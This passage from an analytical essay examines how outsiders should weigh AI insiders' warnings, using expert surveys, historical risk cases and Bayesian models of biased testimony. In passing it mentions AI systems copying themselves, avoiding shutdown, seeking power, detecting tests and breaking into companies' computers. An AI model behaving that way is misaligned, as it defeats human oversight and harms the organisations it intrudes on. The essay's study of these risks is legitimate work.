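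Panel members assigned probabilities to levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by impact. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The table shows the average expected level. The expert and superforecaster figures come from 264 people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
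|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by 53%, from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters moved past the experts' starting level, but by then the experts had moved too. Anyone who had questioned the experts only in 2025 would have thought the whole gap had closed. Meanwhile, the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Publishing evidence doesn't ensure that people read it or find it relevant.

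Forecasters had good reason to revise their predictions. In the same survey, all three groups' median forecasts were that the best model would complete tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR measured Claude Mythos at just over three hours before the survey closed.

We can still learn little about insiders from these figures, because most of the experts don't work at frontier labs. The convergence was mainly between two groups of outsiders. Individuals also hardly moved, with 74% staying within one level of their earlier forecast. The scale measures impact rather than danger, so a technology could reach level 9 by curing diseases or by killing people. In the spring survey, 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

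### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

People have changed their minds much less about the danger itself. In April and May 2023, after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had failed to bring experts' and superforecasters' views closer together, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 worried participants were all experts, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy or others in the effective altruism movement.

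The participants read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the results.

| Median chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

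The gap shrank by 20%, from 24.9 points to 19.9. Nearly all of that came from the worried group. Measured in points, the sceptics closed less than a thousandth of the gap. The worried group's shift overstates how far debate persuaded them, because three of the six who lowered their estimates said they were instead reassured that politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

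The study tested whether arguments and public facts could bring participants' estimates closer together, since nobody supplied secret evidence from a lab. To find future facts that might do the same, the organisers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

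That 5% is an average over both possible answers, so a surprising answer could move people further. Several facts together could also move people further than one, although they would overlap. In one of the institute's illustrations, a sceptic who starts at 1% would move to about 3.4% if a fairly unlikely warning sign appeared, which more than triples the estimate but leaves it far below 20%.

The two groups mostly agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would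 respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the harm humans had done to less intelligent species.

A lab that wants to persuade sceptical outsiders should therefore publish records of models resisting shutdown or seeking power, in enough detail for others to check. Higher test scores would persuade them less, since most questions about AI's general abilities hardly divided the participants. The July 2026 break-ins are closer to what the sceptics said would change their minds, and the institute could learn a lot by asking the same 22 people for new estimates.

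The participants were chosen because they disagreed, so a typical pair of insiders and outsiders might converge more easily. The worried group also wasn't selected for working at frontier labs. Still, the study suggests that much of the disagreement between Hubinger and a sceptic could remain even if both read all of Anthropic's files.

Even if outsiders' estimates shifted a lot, some of the shift could come from learning that their peers had changed their minds. Another of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mostly because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though some may want to fit in. Outsiders reading a lab's files should therefore write down their new estimates before learning what the other readers concluded.

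## Learning from earlier technologies

When choosing historical comparisons, someone who distrusts companies will think of tobacco, and someone who distrusts alarm will think of failed doomsday predictions. It helps to set a rule for which cases count before choosing any. This section counts a past technology only if insiders and outsiders judged the same risk, both judgements are on record, and we now know what happened.

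Four well-known cases meet the rule, though one meets it only in part. The feared harm happened in two of them.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, worried that the bomb's heat might start a runaway fusion reaction in the air and burn up the planet. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how he raised this with colleagues, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who headed the project's theoretical division. They worked through the physics and concluded that the runaway reaction wouldn't happen.

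Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a secret 1946 report. For the fire to spread, fusing nitrogen nuclei would have to release energy faster than the hot air lost it. According to their summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, at any temperature the air would lose more energy through radiation than it gained from fusion. Reaching the most dangerous temperatures would also take a bomb bigger than 1,000 cubic metres, and even then another cooling process would add to the safety margin. The three physicists still admitted that their argument was complex, lacked good experimental support and needed more work.

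The first nuclear test, in July 1945, doesn't meet the rule because secrecy kept outsiders from judging the risk beforehand, but an underwater test planned for 1946 does. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who admitted he knew little about nuclear physics, feared that the underwater test might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He thought the argument for taking even a tiny risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. The test contaminated the target ships with radioactivity but didn't start a fusion reaction.

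One test without a runaway reaction proves little, since even a 10% risk would usually have ended the same way. Stronger evidence came in 1979, when two physicists calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has, and the bomb would need to be about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest one ever exploded. The insiders were therefore right. Their calculation was based on well-understood physics, and other physicists could check it once it was public.

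### Geneticists who feared their own work

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford made a recombinant DNA molecule, which joins genetic material from different organisms. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study of how scientists handled the risk, notes that some of the DNA came from a cancer virus. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that another biologist, Robert Pollack, raised concerns about laboratory workers' safety before Berg had published. Others feared that harmless microbes would acquire genes for making toxins, resisting antibiotics or causing cancer.

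In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists called for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments, and researchers everywhere observed it. In February 1975 scientists, lawyers, officials and journalists met at Asilomar in California. They decided that the research should continue under strict guidelines, although some prominent participants objected.

Looking back after 20 years in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) recalled that some scientists and officials had been certain that restarting the research was a blunder, while other scientists saw no risk at all. They concluded that the scientists who saw no risk were right. By then, researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and had learned that species also exchange DNA in nature. The early precautions may have prevented some accidents, but they can't explain the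 whole safety record, because by 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them.

The scientists who called for the halt gave up months of work in a fast-moving field. Their warning went against their own interests, yet it was still too pessimistic. Financial incentives in the Asilomar case also favoured the correct side, because anyone hoping to sell products had a reason to play down the danger. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) traces both the safety fears and the commercial hopes to the same early experiment.

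Insiders knew how to do the experiments, but in 1975 they had little data on how cells with foreign genes would behave. Berg and Singer credit those who saw no risk with intuition and expertise, but the worried scientists were experts too, and nobody at the time could have known whose intuition to trust. Scientists overestimated both how much harm the technology would do and how soon it would lead to useful products.

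### Exxon's climate projections

In 2015 journalists uncovered memos showing that Exxon's scientists had been warning its executives about global warming since at least 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested how accurate those scientists were. The researchers found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003 in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers. Company scientists produced 12 of these, mostly with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

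One of their measures was a skill score, which compares a projection with a forecast of no change:

1 − (typical error of the projection ÷ typical error of a no-change forecast)

Suppose a scientist projects 1.0°C of warming and the true figure is 0.8°C. A forecast of no warming would have been off by 0.8°C. The scientist was off by 0.2°C, a quarter of that error, so the projection scores 75%. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one less accurate than a forecast of no warming scores below zero.

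| | Exxon's projections | Academic and government projections |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Average skill score | 67% (72–75% for Exxon's own models) | 69% |
| Stated uncertainty | ±21% | ±16% |

Supran and colleagues found that between 63% and 83% of Exxon's projections were consistent with later temperatures, depending on the counting method. On the simplest count, six of the 16 projections missed. Two overestimated the warming and four underestimated it. The knowledge explanation predicts errors in both directions.

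The company's leaders publicly cast doubt on climate science, although its own scientists had never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy of emphasising scientific uncertainty. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven" models or "sheer speculation", and in 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent".

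Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and those lawsuits are stronger if Exxon's scientists were right. But the projections and the temperature records are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison. It is less clear what executives believed, because the documents show that managers received the projections but not that they accepted them.

Exxon's scientists knew about as much as academics did, but no more. An outsider in 1985 could have ignored the company and relied on scientific journals without losing much. Exxon's scientists also published in those journals, and one of them co-wrote the 1985 paper that contained the most accurate projection, with a skill score of 99%.

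### The Titan submersible

The American company OceanGate built a submersible, Titan, to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends, an unusual design for such depths. In January 2018 the company's director of marine operations inspected it and listed 26 components that needed repair or further attention. His *Quality Inspection Report* noted that he couldn't examine one of the glued surfaces, and asked for a non-destructive test of the joint.

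According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), the director spent two hours arguing with the chief executive, Stockton Rush, and other managers for more hull tests. OceanGate fired him four days later. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and he withdrew the complaint that December, before the agency had begun to investigate. The Coast Guard does not name him, but Michigan Public (2025) identifies him as David Lochridge.

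Outsiders reached similar conclusions without his access. In March 2018, more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter warning that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. In April 2019, an experienced submersible pilot joined a test dive, heard noises like gunshots from one part of the hull, and told Rush that they suggested a defect there. OceanGate's director of engineering also refused to approve that summer's *Titanic* dives. In late May, another pilot found a crack about four feet long.

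OceanGate cancelled the summer's dives but told customers that the problem was its support ship. It later retired the hull and built a second one from the same kinds of material. On 18 June 2023 the second hull imploded, killing Rush and the four other people aboard. The people who gave the early warnings were talking about the first hull, so they didn't predict this exact accident, but they were right that the company was taking a dangerous approach to an unproven design.

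OceanGate also had newer evidence that it failed to use. The U.S. Coast Guard found that Titan's sensors had recorded signs of serious structural damage in 2022, but couldn't tell whether the company had overlooked, misunderstood or ignored them. *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* (Fatimah, 2025) reports that a second federal investigation found the company didn't know the submersible was damaged. By 2023 OceanGate no longer had a director of engineering. Like OpenAI before the July break-ins, it had important data that no one in charge understood.

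Rush had a financial motive to keep diving, but he probably believed the hull was safe, since he piloted Titan himself, including on a solo dive to 3,939 metres in December 2018. The risk he took, like Coxon's forfeited stock, is evidence that he believed what he said, but it isn't evidence that he was right.

### Private assessments and public statements

| Case | Did insiders have better information? | Did they believe it? | Did they say it publicly? | Who was right? |
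|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the air or sea | Yes | Yes, with some caution | Only after the war | Insiders, who saw no real danger |
| Recombinant DNA | Slightly, but they had few data | They disagreed | Yes, before any harm | The scientists who saw little or no risk |
| Exxon | About the same as academics | The scientists did, but executives' views are unclear | Scientists did in journals, while company leaders cast doubt | The company's scientists and academics |
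| Titan | Yes | Technical staff did, but Rush didn't | No, the company blamed its ship | Technical staff and outside professionals |

The last two rows suggest that private technical assessments are more accurate than public corporate statements. The Challenger disaster is a similar case, since NASA's working engineers gave much more realistic estimates of the risk than its managers. In all three organisations, bad news threatened plans that leaders wanted to continue, and the people closest to the measurements had less reason than their leaders to hide or dismiss it.

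However, Exxon's scientists did some of their best work in public, so secrecy doesn't explain why the assessments were accurate. The useful distinction is between people reporting measurements and people speaking for the company. The surveys of industry toxicologists suggest that even technical staff can share their employer's outlook. It is reassuring that Exxon's climate scientists still projected as much warming as independent scientists did.

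The pattern looks stronger than it is because journalists and investigators mostly search the records of companies that they already suspect or that have had a disaster. Suppose 20 companies in 100 hide bad news, and outsiders eventually read the files of half of those 20 but only one in 20 of the rest. Of the 14 companies whose files they read, 10, or 71%, will have hidden bad news. We therefore can't infer from three striking cases how often a company's public statements are less accurate than its private ones.

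The earliest projection in the Exxon study, from a private 1977 briefing for the company's top managers, is an exception. It overstated the warming so much that its skill score was below zero, which means a public prediction of no warming at all would have been more accurate. The atomic scientists are a different kind of exception, because their public and private assessments agreed. Bethe correctly explained in public in 1946 why a bomb couldn't ignite the air or sea, and did so again after another physicist revived the fear in 1975.

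Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, is a commercial exception. In 1977 American regulators proposed banning it because it had caused cancer in rats. The industry campaigned publicly against the ban, insisting that saccharin was safe, and later research supported that claim. A full test of the pattern would also need the companies' private assessments.

### Checking for forgotten false alarms

Warnings that came true are easier to remember, so a list of historical cases may contain too many of them. Hansen and Tickner looked for warnings that had proved false in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They collected 88 cases that critics had called unnecessary health or environmental regulation and checked each against scientific reviews.

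Only four of the 88 cases proved to be regulatory false alarms: saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease, and the 1976 swine flu that led to mass vaccination in the United States. About a third were real risks, and another third were still undecided. Most of the rest were alarms that governments never acted on, risks that critics had defined too narrowly, or attempts to reduce one danger that increased another.

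If a third of the cases is about 29, real risks outnumbered confirmed false alarms by roughly seven to one. This supports taking warnings seriously, but it doesn't mean that seven warnings in eight come true. Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if a government had regulated the risk and scientists later had high confidence that it wasn't real. Their rule excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine in response. This makes sense in a study of excessive regulation, but an estimate of how often alarmed people are wrong should include such cases.

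The 88 cases weren't a random sample of warnings either. They came mainly from a few critics of regulation, who had no reason to list warnings that everyone accepts were right, such as those about smoking. These critics would also have missed alarms that people quickly forgot. The agency that published the report has the opposite leaning, since its earlier volume covered only warnings that governments had ignored for too long. The chapter is useful for finding false alarms, but it can't be used to estimate how often warnings in general are right.

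False alarms can also do harm. Some people died because of the 1976 vaccination campaign, and the feared epidemic never came. Outsiders therefore can't assume that believing an AI warning is safe, although the possible losses from wrongly believing a warning and wrongly dismissing one differ greatly in size.

### How far the cases apply to AI

No case of human extinction could meet the selection rule, because nobody would be left to record it. Every fear of extinction that people can look back on must therefore have been a false alarm or have concerned a disaster that was avoided, however dangerous the technology was. The absence of these disasters is good evidence about the risks of bombs and DNA research, but very weak evidence that fears of extinction are usually wrong.

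The atomic scientists could also compare the energy a fire would gain with the energy it would lose, and show a wide margin of safety. Nobody has an equation for whether a much more capable AI system will pursue its developers' goals, or whether people could stop it if it didn't. Neither Hubinger's 10% nor the sceptics' estimates near zero can be derived this way. Bridgman's complaint about taking small risks with everyone's lives on weak arguments was mistaken about the physics of 1946, but it is a stronger objection where no such calculation exists.

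The warnings about recombinant DNA at Asilomar are the closest match to the present ones. Scientists there publicly voiced fears about their own technology before it had hurt anyone, and with little direct evidence. They overestimated the danger, which is a good reason not to treat the alarm of sincere experts as proof. But they could test their fears with small, contained experiments and relax the rules as results came in. Tests on today's AI models may reveal less about stronger ones, particularly if models can detect when they are being tested. Another difference is that AI systems have already broken into other companies' computers, whereas Berg and Singer knew of no comparable harm from recombinant DNA.

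The geneticists stopped the experiments they feared, while AI labs are still building. This does not necessarily mean, as some critics believe, that the labs' alarm is insincere. Teller kept working on nuclear weapons after raising the possibility that one might end the world. His colleagues' calculations had reassured him, and the United States was at war. An alarmed AI researcher may similarly keep working because they think a rival will build the technology anyway, but they have no comparable calculation to reassure them.

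The Exxon and OceanGate cases suggest that a lab's private assessment will be more worrying than its public one. The two versions of Anthropic's August risk report fit this pattern, since the private version put the speed-up in research closer to the company's danger threshold. But unlike Exxon and OceanGate, which profited from reassuring people, AI labs may also profit from alarming them. None of these cases involves a company that publicly exaggerated how deadly its own product was to sell it, so they can't show how common that is.

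Outsiders could learn more from assessments that lab staff write for colleagues who must act on them, especially those written before a public controversy began. But journalists found Exxon's first warnings 38 years after its scientists gave them, and the Coast Guard published Lochridge's inspection report only after five people had died. Independent evaluators would need to see the equivalent AI documents while a lab could still change its plans.

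## Calculating how much an insider's statement should move an estimate

Until evaluators can read those documents, most outsiders have only an insider's word. They can still work out roughly how far it should move their own estimate by guessing how good the insider's evidence is and how likely the insider would have been to say the same thing without that evidence.

The calculation is easier in odds than in percentages. A 5% chance of catastrophe means odds of 1 to 19. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after learning something new, is

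new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. A ratio of 4 turns odds of 1 to 19, a 5% chance, into odds of 4 to 19, a 17% chance. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

### An insider who might sound the alarm anyway

Suppose an insider's private evidence points the right way with probability *q*. Suppose also that with probability *b* the insider sounds the alarm whatever the evidence looks like, and otherwise reports it honestly. If a catastrophe is coming, the chance of hearing an alarm is *b* + (1 − *b*)*q*. If none is coming, it is *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*). The likelihood ratio of an alarm is therefore

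[*b* + (1 − *b*)*q*] ÷ [*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*)]

When *q* is 0.8, the ratio for an insider who always reports honestly is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. If the insider sounds the alarm half the time regardless of what they believe, and otherwise reports honestly, the ratio falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. The table shows how an alarm changes three starting estimates.

| Chance of an alarm regardless (*b*) | Likelihood ratio | From 1% | From 5% | From 20% |
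|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.9% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 7% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 6% | 22% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |

A moderate bias greatly reduces how much an insider's alarm should raise an estimate. With *b* at 0.5, an alarm raises a 5% estimate by about 2 points instead of 12, to about 7%. Halving the 12 points would give 11%, which is much too high.

Money is only one reason for a high *b*. A researcher who feared AI before joining a lab, and would still fear it whatever the tests showed, has a *b* close to 1, so even a sincere warning from them is almost no evidence about what the lab has found.

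### When the bias runs towards reassurance

If the insider reassures people half the time regardless of the evidence, an alarm comes only when the insider is reporting honestly and the evidence looks bad. The chance of that is 0.4 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.1 if it isn't, so the ratio is still 4. This bias makes alarms rarer but no less informative. It does make reassurances less informative, because they are now only 1.5 times as likely when no catastrophe is coming as when one is. A reassurance from this insider lowers a 5% estimate to 3.4%, while one from an honest insider would lower it to 1.3%.

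This is why statements against interest count for more. A speaker with reasons not to raise the alarm is unlikely to raise it without evidence. But if *q* is 0.5, the private evidence is no better than a coin flip, and an alarm has a ratio of 1 however much the speaker gives up to sound it. The geneticists who halted their own experiments in 1974 were sincere, but they had little data on the danger they feared. A statement against one interest can also serve another. A researcher who loses money by warning people may gain standing among friends who share the fear.

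### Hubinger's statement under both versions

People disagree about which way Hubinger's interest would bias him. Serazio and Jacobin treat talk of extinction as a sales pitch, which would mean a bias towards alarm. Alexander replies that such corporate plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb".

Anthropic's filing for its share sale is slight evidence for Alexander's side. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company listed human extinction among the reasons its shares might lose value, along with the usual warnings to investors, its dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. The threat of lawsuits gives any such list a high *b*, but this one wasn't routine. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls its risk factors some of the most extreme in the history of share offerings.

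Hubinger also made the reassuring statement that current risks are low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). The table gives the ratio for each statement, assuming *q* is 0.8 and the bias operates half the time.

| Statement | If the bias is towards alarm | If the bias is towards reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade | 1.5 towards danger | 4 towards danger |
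| Current risks are low | 4 towards safety | 1.5 towards safety |

The two statements are about different systems, so they don't cancel out. A reader who thinks Hubinger exaggerates danger should find him especially believable when he says today's models are fairly safe.

Someone who thinks the bias is equally likely to run either way should average the chances of hearing an alarm and then take the ratio, rather than average the ratios 1.5 and 4. If a catastrophe is coming, the chance is 0.9 for an insider who leans towards alarm and 0.4 for one who leans the other way, which average 0.65. If it isn't, the chances are 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.35. The ratio is 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.9, which raises a 5% estimate to about 9%. This ratio is closer to 1.5 than to 4 because insiders who lean towards alarm sound more alarms. Hearing one raises the chance that the speaker leans that way from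 50% to 84%.

The starting estimate also has to be for the same outcome as the insider's statement. Five per cent is high for human extinction by 2036, given that the median LEAP expert gave 5% to a smaller catastrophe by 2050 even with rapid progress. An outsider who starts at 1% would end between 1.5% and 3.9%. Reaching 10% from Hubinger's statement alone would require a ratio of 11. Even if he had no bias, his private evidence about extinction would have to point the right way 92% of the time. Nobody has shown that any insider's evidence on that question is nearly that good.

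It would help to know what Hubinger believed before he saw anything inside a lab. If he moved from 5% to 10%, the evidence he saw had a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. If he was already at 10%, the evidence left his estimate unchanged on balance, and outsiders have no reason to change theirs because of it.

### Choosing values for *q* and *b*

The earlier checks give rough values for *q*. Lab staff were at least mostly right about what a system had done in six of seven settled cases, so 0.8 is reasonable for claims about capability. This is only a loose estimate, because that record shows how often claims were true, while *q* is how often the evidence points the right way. For claims about catastrophe, *q* should be much closer to 0.5, since nobody has had feedback on such judgements. With *q* at 0.6, an alarm from an unbiased insider has a ratio of only 1.5. If the insider would sound the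 alarm half the time regardless of the evidence, the ratio falls to 1.1.

Drug research shows how to estimate *b*. Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs. The study found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If the drugs were equally good and the non-profit studies were unbiased, about 87% of the company studies that should have been unfavourable came out favourable. With *b* at 0.87, a company's praise for its drug has a ratio of about 1.1.

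That is probably too harsh, because companies may have chosen better drugs to test. The later Cochrane review found that industry studies reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as others. If the other studies did so half the time, *b* would be about 0.34 and the ratio about 1.8. So estimates of *b* differ widely even for an industry that researchers have studied for decades, and where they know the direction of the financial incentive.

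The best way to judge an individual AI insider's statements is to check whether they change when the evidence does. Kokotajlo postponed his forecast and later brought it forward, which suggests a low *b*. Outsiders can learn more from Amodei's call for a slowdown than from his general fear of superintelligence, because he had that fear before Anthropic existed, while the call reversed his 2023 view.

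### Ten colleagues with the same evidence

If ten insiders warn of catastrophe for completely separate reasons, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten warnings with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 58 and raise a 5% estimate to 75%. If all ten insiders hold the same view for the same reasons, the combined ratio is still 1.5 and the estimate rises to only 7%.

Goldman proves the general rule. Once one expert has spoken, a second expert's agreement multiplies the ratio by

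chance of agreeing if the claim is true ÷ chance of agreeing if the claim is false

where both chances assume that the first expert has already endorsed the claim. A follower who always agrees with a guru adds a factor of 1. So does someone who agrees only 40% of the time, if that 40% is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. To add anything, the second expert must have some chance of catching the first one's mistakes. An expert might do that by running a separate experiment, or by hearing the first expert's reasons and testing them against objections the first expert hadn't considered.

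Lab colleagues usually fall between these extremes. Suppose ten of them read the same incident reports, which support the correct conclusion 80% of the time, and each reader has a 90% chance of interpreting them correctly. One reader's alarm raises a 5% estimate to 13%. Ten alarms raise it to 17%, and a thousand couldn't raise it further. Extra readers add certainty about what the reports show, but not about whether the reports are misleading.

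The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople should treat experts as independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. AI safety is a small field whose members have worked together and read each other's essays for years, so Goldman's assumption is safer here.

Independence also depends on the claim. Marks and Benton could have contradicted Coxon about how afraid Anthropic's staff are, so their agreement was some evidence on that question, but it was much weaker evidence on whether AI will kill everyone. On that second question, if three outside evaluators each had separate evidence with a ratio of 2, their combined ratio would be 8, twice that of any number of colleagues reading those incident reports.

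### What silence is worth

Labs also leave a lot unsaid. *Good News and Bad News* (1981), by the economist Paul Milgrom, shows when silence should count as bad news. It models a game between a salesman and a buyer in which the salesman may hide facts about the product but can't lie about them. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument in 1980.

If five labs have safety results of 1 (the worst) through 5 (the best) and all stay silent, outsiders assume each has the average, 3. The labs with a 4 or a 5 then gain by publishing. The average among the silent labs drops to 2, so the lab with a 3 publishes too, and then the lab with a 2. Only the worst lab has no reason to publish, so outsiders can correctly assume that the lab still silent has a 1. By this argument, a lab with strong evidence that its unreleased models are safe would disclose it, as would an insider with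 strong evidence of danger.

The argument requires that publishing has no downside and that outsiders can tell when information is being withheld. Neither is true of frontier labs. Publishing a test may teach attackers how to misuse a model or help a rival train one, and employees who speak may be breaking a contract. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a lab's hidden results are bad, and a lab with bad results always stays silent. If labs with good results stay silent only 10% of the time, silence is 10 times as likely from a lab with bad results, and observing it raises the estimate from 20% to 71%. If labs with good results stay silent 80% of the time to protect security and trade secrets, the ratio is 1.25 and the estimate rises to only 24%.

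Outsiders often don't know whether a lab has run a particular test, so they can't distinguish a lab that withholds a bad result from one that has no result. A lab that expects bad news can also avoid having to explain it by not running the test. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) adds that people may keep quiet when they are unsure what their audience wants to hear. That could apply to a lab whose investors might find the same test result either impressive or frightening.

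People also tend to trust silence too much. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 324 people played a version of Milgrom's game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, and the other then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. About 95% of players with a 4 or a 5 revealed it, but most players with a 2 hid it, which earned them more because guessers overestimated hidden numbers. Over 45 rounds, play reached the theoretical result only when people switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Outsiders rarely learn what a lab was hiding, so they have little chance to correct the same mistake.

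Outsiders can learn more from a lab's silence if they get the lab to disclose when it is withholding something, as METR did in its agreement with Anthropic. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Readers of a lab's short safety summary could reasonably assume the same about the facts it leaves out.

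### Discounting a motive too much or too little

A reader who dismisses an alarm because of the speaker's motive sets *b* to 1, which leaves their earlier estimate unchanged. An alarm could lower that estimate only if insiders were more likely to sound it when there was no danger than when there was, and a motive to exaggerate doesn't imply that.

People can also make the opposite mistake and discount advice too little after hearing about a conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to guessers, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. The researchers paid guessers for accuracy, but paid some advisers for accurate guesses and others for high ones. They told only some guessers about the conflict.

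| | Advisers paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, guessers not told | Paid for high guesses, guessers told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $4 more than those with unbiased advisers did, but the advice they received was almost $8 higher. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that they felt less guilty because the guessers had been warned.

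The coin jars weren't an ideal test because people tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment that used house prices to avoid this problem. The houses had sold for about $190,000. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $236,000 on average when the conflict was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it.

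Later experiments by other researchers found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect or guessers could punish them. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object that those experiments made it unrealistically easy to tell when an adviser was lying. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the objection applies well to AI, where nobody can yet show that a 10% estimate was exaggerated. Cain and Banker also argue that most such bias is unintentional, so an insider who discloses stock and sincerely tries to be objective may still be biased.

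A number can influence people even when they distrust its source. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. The suggestions pulled their estimates up or down, and warning them that someone was trying to mislead them made no significant difference. Outsiders should therefore write down their own estimate of extinction risk before they look at an insider's.

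### Choosing between experts who disagree

Outsiders also hear from experts who are much less worried than Hubinger. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to decide which of two experts to trust.

| Evidence | How it helps here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One side may answer objections while the other doesn't | A quick, polished speaker can seem better informed |
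| Agreement from other experts | Some may have separate evidence | Many have read the same reports and essays |
| Other experts' ratings, including credentials | They show skill at building or testing models | No credential shows skill at predicting extinction |
| Interests and biases | They help to set *b* | People dispute which way the interests run |
| Track record | It helps to set *q* | Nobody has a record on AI catastrophes |

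Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence, and explains how a layperson can use them. Few people can calculate the date of a future eclipse, but anyone can look up on that date and see whether the astronomer was right. Laypeople can check forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year in the same way, but not a forecast of human extinction.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that such evidence won't reliably give laypeople a better-justified view when experts conflict. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. That claim is too broad for questions with quick feedback, such as whether a training run is failing, but it is plausible for the chance of catastrophe. If both papers are right about the chance of catastrophe, *q*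 is close to 0.5 for both experts, and an outsider should stay near their starting estimate and needn't choose between them.
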